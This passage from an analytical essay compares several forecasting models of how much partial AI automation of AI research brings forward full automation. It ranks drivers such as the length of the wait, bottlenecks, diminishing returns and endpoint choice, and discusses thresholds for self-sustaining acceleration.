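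The wait is the time from the date of the inputs to full automation without AI's help. The August range for the automated coder spans three people's median forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The corrected row for the AI 2027 model accounts for the interpolation error and diminishing returns.

### Years and proportions

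In the toy formula, the proportion of the wait that AI saves depends only on the final multiplier. If the multiplier is 4, AI saves 46% of the wait, whether full automation is three years away or twenty. Models with the same final multiplier but different waits would therefore give the same proportion but different numbers of years.

The table gives this idea only weak support. The savings in years differ by a factor of eight, from nine months to six years, and so do the proportions. Without the November 2026 row, the proportions range from 10% to 52%, a factor of five.

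Solving the formula backwards from each proportion gives a final multiplier of about 1.2 for Kwa's model, 1.7 for Davidson's original inputs, 2.1 for the re-run, and 2.8 or 5.5 for the AI 2027 model as launched. For the November 2026 row, the multiplier would have to climb from 1.7 to more than 20 within three months. That probably reflects a mismatch between the dates, because the early one comes from a selected set of simulations and the later ones from a straight-line extrapolation.

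The models differ both in how much AI helps research and in how long full automation takes. The rest of the comparison covers each source of difference separately and shows how much it changes the number of years saved.

### The length of the wait

Without help from AI, the wait for full automation equals the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed, divided by the number gained each year. In 2023 Davidson estimated that full automation needed 11.5 more orders of magnitude, and a wait of 27 years implies growth of 0.43 orders a year. The 2025 re-run needs 5.3 orders and gains about 1.1 a year, which takes five years. The smaller compute requirement accounts for a little less than half of the drop from 27 years to five, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

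Davidson deliberately chose a slow pace of algorithmic progress. In most measurements, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Open Philanthropy assumed a doubling time of two and a half years for the kind of training that leads to full automation. It estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

With the new inputs, the saving falls from six years to between one and two. Part of that fall occurs because progress without AI is now faster, so the same contribution from AI saves less time. Six years at the original pace equals 2.6 orders of magnitude of progress, while a year and a half at the new pace equals 1.6. AI's contribution therefore shrinks by three quarters when measured in years, but by only a little over a third when measured as progress.

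The wait also accounts for about 60% of the difference between Davidson's original result and Kwa's on a logarithmic scale, since Davidson's wait is 3.5 times as long and his saving is eight times as large.

### The choice of endpoint

AI usually saves more time when a model uses a later endpoint, because the extra work comes when AI helps most. In Kwa's model, AI brings 95% automation forward by four months and 99% automation forward by nine.

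Details of a definition can also affect the estimate. Of the 42 months in Lifland's median gaps, about seven are for making the superhuman coder fast and cheap enough to meet the definition that Lifland and Jurkovic use. If AI closes that gap last, with the multiplier approaching 8.5, those seven months of work take about two. The speed and cost requirement then accounts for five of the 15 months that AI saves under the intended formula.

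An interval can be shorter when it covers automation of the whole economy rather than of research alone. In Davidson's simulations with varied inputs, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research but 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it may already do most AI research, which speeds up the remaining automation.

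That advantage depends on better algorithms improving AI at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have economic value. Progress on narrow capabilities could accelerate while a lack of data from other fields holds back progress on broad ones. AI's help with research would then bring forward the arrival of an automated coder by much more than the arrival of AI that can do every job.

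Differences in the endpoint still can't explain most of the spread. Davidson's original run gives six years and the re-run gives one to two, even though both use the same endpoint.

### When AI starts to help

In the toy formula, AI saves 4.6 years if it starts to help when ten years of human-only work remain, and 2.3 years if it starts when five remain.

The feedback in Davidson's model is stronger than its effect on the whole wait suggests. Once AI can do 20% of tasks, its help shortens the remaining wait from twelve years to five, a cut of 58%. But training runs must first grow by seven and a half orders of magnitude with little help from AI, so the saving is only 22% of the whole wait. In Kwa's model, AI already does more than a third of research tasks at the start, yet its further help cuts the wait by only 10%. Measured by the percentage cut in the wait once AI does substantial work,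 Davidson's feedback is therefore about six times as strong as Kwa's.

The estimates differ partly because Davidson's model also includes faster chip design and a larger economy. Much of the remaining difference comes from different assumptions about how easily other bottlenecks slow research down.

### Tasks and chips that hold research back

Reasonable disagreement about bottlenecks can change the estimated time saved by a factor of two or three. In METR's published equations, raising the exponent on labour from 0.21 to 0.55 increases the saving from nine months to 25 months. In the AI 2027 model, cutting the final multiplier from 8.5 to 2 reduces the saving on a 60-month gap from 21 months to nine months.

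Cunningham and colleagues describe another bottleneck, which none of the five models represents. AI may be good at improving some training algorithms and poor at improving others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8, and even unlimited improvement to that process could only double total efficiency. AI progress would then come in spurts, stalling until AI learns to improve the other process.

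Some algorithms can also improve only up to a limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI's early successes are mostly of this kind, today's speed-up will save a fixed amount of time and then fade, and a model that extends it smoothly to full automation will overstate the time saved. Such a brief speed-up is most likely in tasks that can be tested quickly and with little compute, such as making a model run faster. It is less likely in designing architectures, which take more compute to test.

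### Diminishing returns

All the recent models with direct help from AI include diminishing returns, but the April 2025 model mostly ignored them. Kwa's equations show roughly how much this matters. If AI's boost multiplied the growth rate of software directly, as in the April model, while human research still faced diminishing returns, AI would reach 99% automation around September 2031. Its further help would then save about 25 months instead of nine.

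Changing β, the strength of diminishing returns, has much less effect on the number of years saved because β applies to people as well as AI. Ignoring diminishing returns for AI alone removes only the limit on AI's lead.

### What the 2026 estimates of returns imply

Economists have been trying to establish when this loop could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their simplest version with AI, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

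return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points. The product of the return, these 6.5 points and the proportional increase in research effort per point therefore exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 15%.

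Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's coding agent in February 2025. Even if AI's help rose over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported, the average gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves.

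AI can save years without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At 9% a point, the product is 0.56. Each 1% that people add to algorithmic efficiency then leads AI to add another 0.56%, then a further 0.32%, and so on. The total approaches 2.3%, so AI would eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would with outside inputs alone. If a fourfold uplift to researchers raises research effort only 2.1-fold because experiment compute is scarce, as under Redwood Research's exponents, the gain falls to about 5% a point and the long-run speed-up falls to 1.4 or 1.5 times.

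The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first phase of training. If progress is tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, so 9% would be above it. But research effort may have grown faster than that, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

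Chan and colleagues report higher returns, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Those figures apply to the period after full automation, when AI supplies all the research labour. They matter for partial automation because they indicate how quickly ideas run out, but putting them directly into the formula above would mix two definitions of research effort.

Kokotajlo's August inputs give a rough check on how the gain per point will change. He assumes that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the part AI adds doubles every five months, and that the index rises by 15 points a year. Each point then adds about 5.5% to coding output today and about 10.5% by the time the uplift reaches 20, the level he sets for an automated coder. With the faster doubling time of 3.5 months, the gain per point reaches 15% at about the same level. Since coding is only part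 of research, these inputs suggest that AI would mostly amplify human progress until there is an automated coder, and that any self-sustaining acceleration would come later.

### Chips, revenue and GDP

Davidson is the only one of these modellers to let AI speed up software research, hardware research and the economy together. Two years before full automation in his simulations, AI adds about as many percentage points to output growth as to software growth, so leaving out its effect on the economy might reduce the number of years saved by up to half. In the final year AI adds much more to software growth than to output growth, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

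Hardware progress responds slowly to faster growth in research spending because it depends on the cumulative total spent. Open Philanthropy calculates that if growth in annual spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%. Faster hardware progress therefore has time to affect a forecast of full automation in 2044, but very little time to affect one for 2028. This is another reason partial automation saves less time when full automation is close.

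An April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (number 35155) by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives a general condition for several loops together to produce self-sustaining acceleration. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the calculation starts with a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one input, such as training compute, speeds up the accumulation of another, such as better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. Roughly, this means that a small rise in all the inputs comes back larger after passing through the whole network.

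The loops can meet the condition together even if none is strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition so that the loop through algorithms, the loops through training compute and data, and the loops through compute for research must add up to at least 1. If the loop through algorithms contributes 0.56, the others together need to contribute at least 0.44. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude from the working paper that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle make up for the tasks AI can't yet do.

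The economic loops look negligible or very strong depending on whose output is counted. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, that implies a strength of about 0.001 for the loop from the wider economy to training compute. But output in the equations can also mean one AI company's revenue. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which would give the same loop a strength of about 1.0, enough to meet the condition alone.

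That second figure is surely too high, because revenue also grows when companies devote more chips to customers or raise their margins, and developers can't all buy more chips at once without pushing up the price. Still, the AI 2027 model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model leave out a real effect. They all take the supply of compute as given, but revenue from AI pays for larger training runs. Whether the resulting speed-up counts as a saving from partial automation depends on the question being asked, because a company could earn that revenue even if AI did none of its research.

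### Compute that grows anyway

If half of progress comes from compute growth that AI doesn't affect, a final multiplier of 4 saves 6.4 years out of 20 instead of 9.2. This reduction is one of the smaller effects. In the midpoint run of Kwa's model, compute directly accounts for about two fifths of the progress to 99% automation.

Partial automation brings full automation forward by less if better algorithms only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first phase of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, an algorithmic advance is useless until developers have enough compute to use it. AI could then invent better algorithms years early but barely bring full automation forward, because developers would still have to wait for enough chips.

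All five models assume that software efficiency multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, which probably biases their estimates of the time saved upward. The bias may be modest, because researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale only because they were trying to improve large training runs. If they had expected less compute, they might have looked for algorithms that work well at smaller scales.

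### Ranking the drivers

The next table ranks the drivers by how much each alone can change the number of years saved. The last column gives each driver's effect as a percentage of the eightfold spread in years saved, on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 8 would count as 100%.

| Driver | Change | Years or months saved | Factor | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | Davidson's model, 2023 inputs to the re-run | 6 years to 1–2 years | About 4 | 67% |
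| Bottlenecks | Kwa's model, labour exponent 0.55 to 0.21 | 25 months to 9 | 2.8 | 49% |
| Diminishing returns | Kwa's model, ignored for AI's help, then included | 25 months to 9 | 2.8 | 49% |
| Endpoint | Kwa's model, 99% automation to 95% | 9 months to 4 | 2.3 | 39% |
| Start of AI's help | Toy formula, last 10 human-only years to last 5 | 4.6 years to 2.3 | 2 | 33% |
| Chips, investment and GDP | Davidson's model, economic channel included, then left out | 6 years to perhaps 3 | Up to 2 | Up to 33% |
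| Compute that grows anyway | Toy formula, none of progress to half | 9.2 years to 6.4 | 1.4 | 17% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the drivers overlap and often offset one another. The factors multiply to about 400, but the models differ by only a factor of eight. Davidson's model, for instance, combines a long wait with a late start for AI's help.

The ranking of the drivers is more certain at the top and bottom than in the middle. The re-run changed several inputs at once, so part of the factor attributed to the length of the wait comes from other drivers, but the length of the wait would still rank first even if its factor were 3. Diminishing returns rank high mainly because of the April 2025 model. Models that include diminishing returns disagree about how AI's help works mainly over bottlenecks.

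### Counting the same help twice

Any model that bases its pace of progress on recent trends risks the double counting that the AI Futures Project corrected in August. This error grows as AI contributes more to the research.

Suppose AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, its help stays constant, and the current trend reaches full automation in four years. Without AI, it would take 6.8 years, so AI saves 2.8 years. A forecaster who mistakes the current trend for the human-only pace would divide the four years by 1.7 and predict full automation in 2.4 years. That forecast is about 20 months too early, and it makes the saving appear to be only 1.6 years. With a speed-up of 1.2, the same mistake would make the forecast only eight months too early.

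The problem mostly doesn't affect Davidson's original inputs, because they come from years when AI did almost no research. Cunningham and colleagues also take their rate of algorithmic progress from a 2024 estimate. In Kwa's equations, the starting pace can include the help AI was already giving in January 2026, so that only later help adds to it, as in the runs above.

However, old data leave out later changes that had nothing to do with AI's help, such as the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Forecasters can instead divide today's pace by today's speed-up from AI, but they disagree about how large that speed-up is. With Tadepalli's factor of at most 1.4 instead of 1.7, the wait without AI in this example is at most 5.6 years, and AI saves at most 1.6 years instead of 2.8.

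### What "off" switches off

A run with the feedback turned off can remove all of AI's help with research or only its future help. Open Philanthropy's baseline removes all of it. Open Philanthropy describes this baseline as a world in which developers build the same AI systems but "just used them for demos". Runs of Kwa's model remove only the future help.

When AI did little, it hardly mattered whether the comparison froze AI's help or removed it. In Kwa's model, removing all of AI's help from January 2026 onward changes the saving from nine months to about ten. By November, the choice mattered a great deal. The AI Futures Project's February 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is five to seven months earlier than if AI's help stayed at its present level, and 11 to 14 months earlier than if AI stopped helping from November. Also removing the help AI gave Anthropic over the previous year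 could add as many as eight months.

A company deciding how far to automate its research from now on needs the smallest of these figures, because it can't undo the help it has already had. The largest figure is the right measure of how much AI has changed the whole course of its own development. Comparing one forecaster's smallest figure with another's largest would make them seem to disagree by a factor of three, even if they agreed about everything else.

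Even with the same definition, estimates can differ because the time people would take without AI's help is a forecast. Before building the full simulation, Davidson used a simple calculation to estimate that people alone would take about eight years to get from 20% automation to 100%. The full model, which has more bottlenecks, gives twelve. With AI's help the interval is about five years, so AI brings full automation forward by about three years under the eight-year forecast and seven under the twelve-year one.
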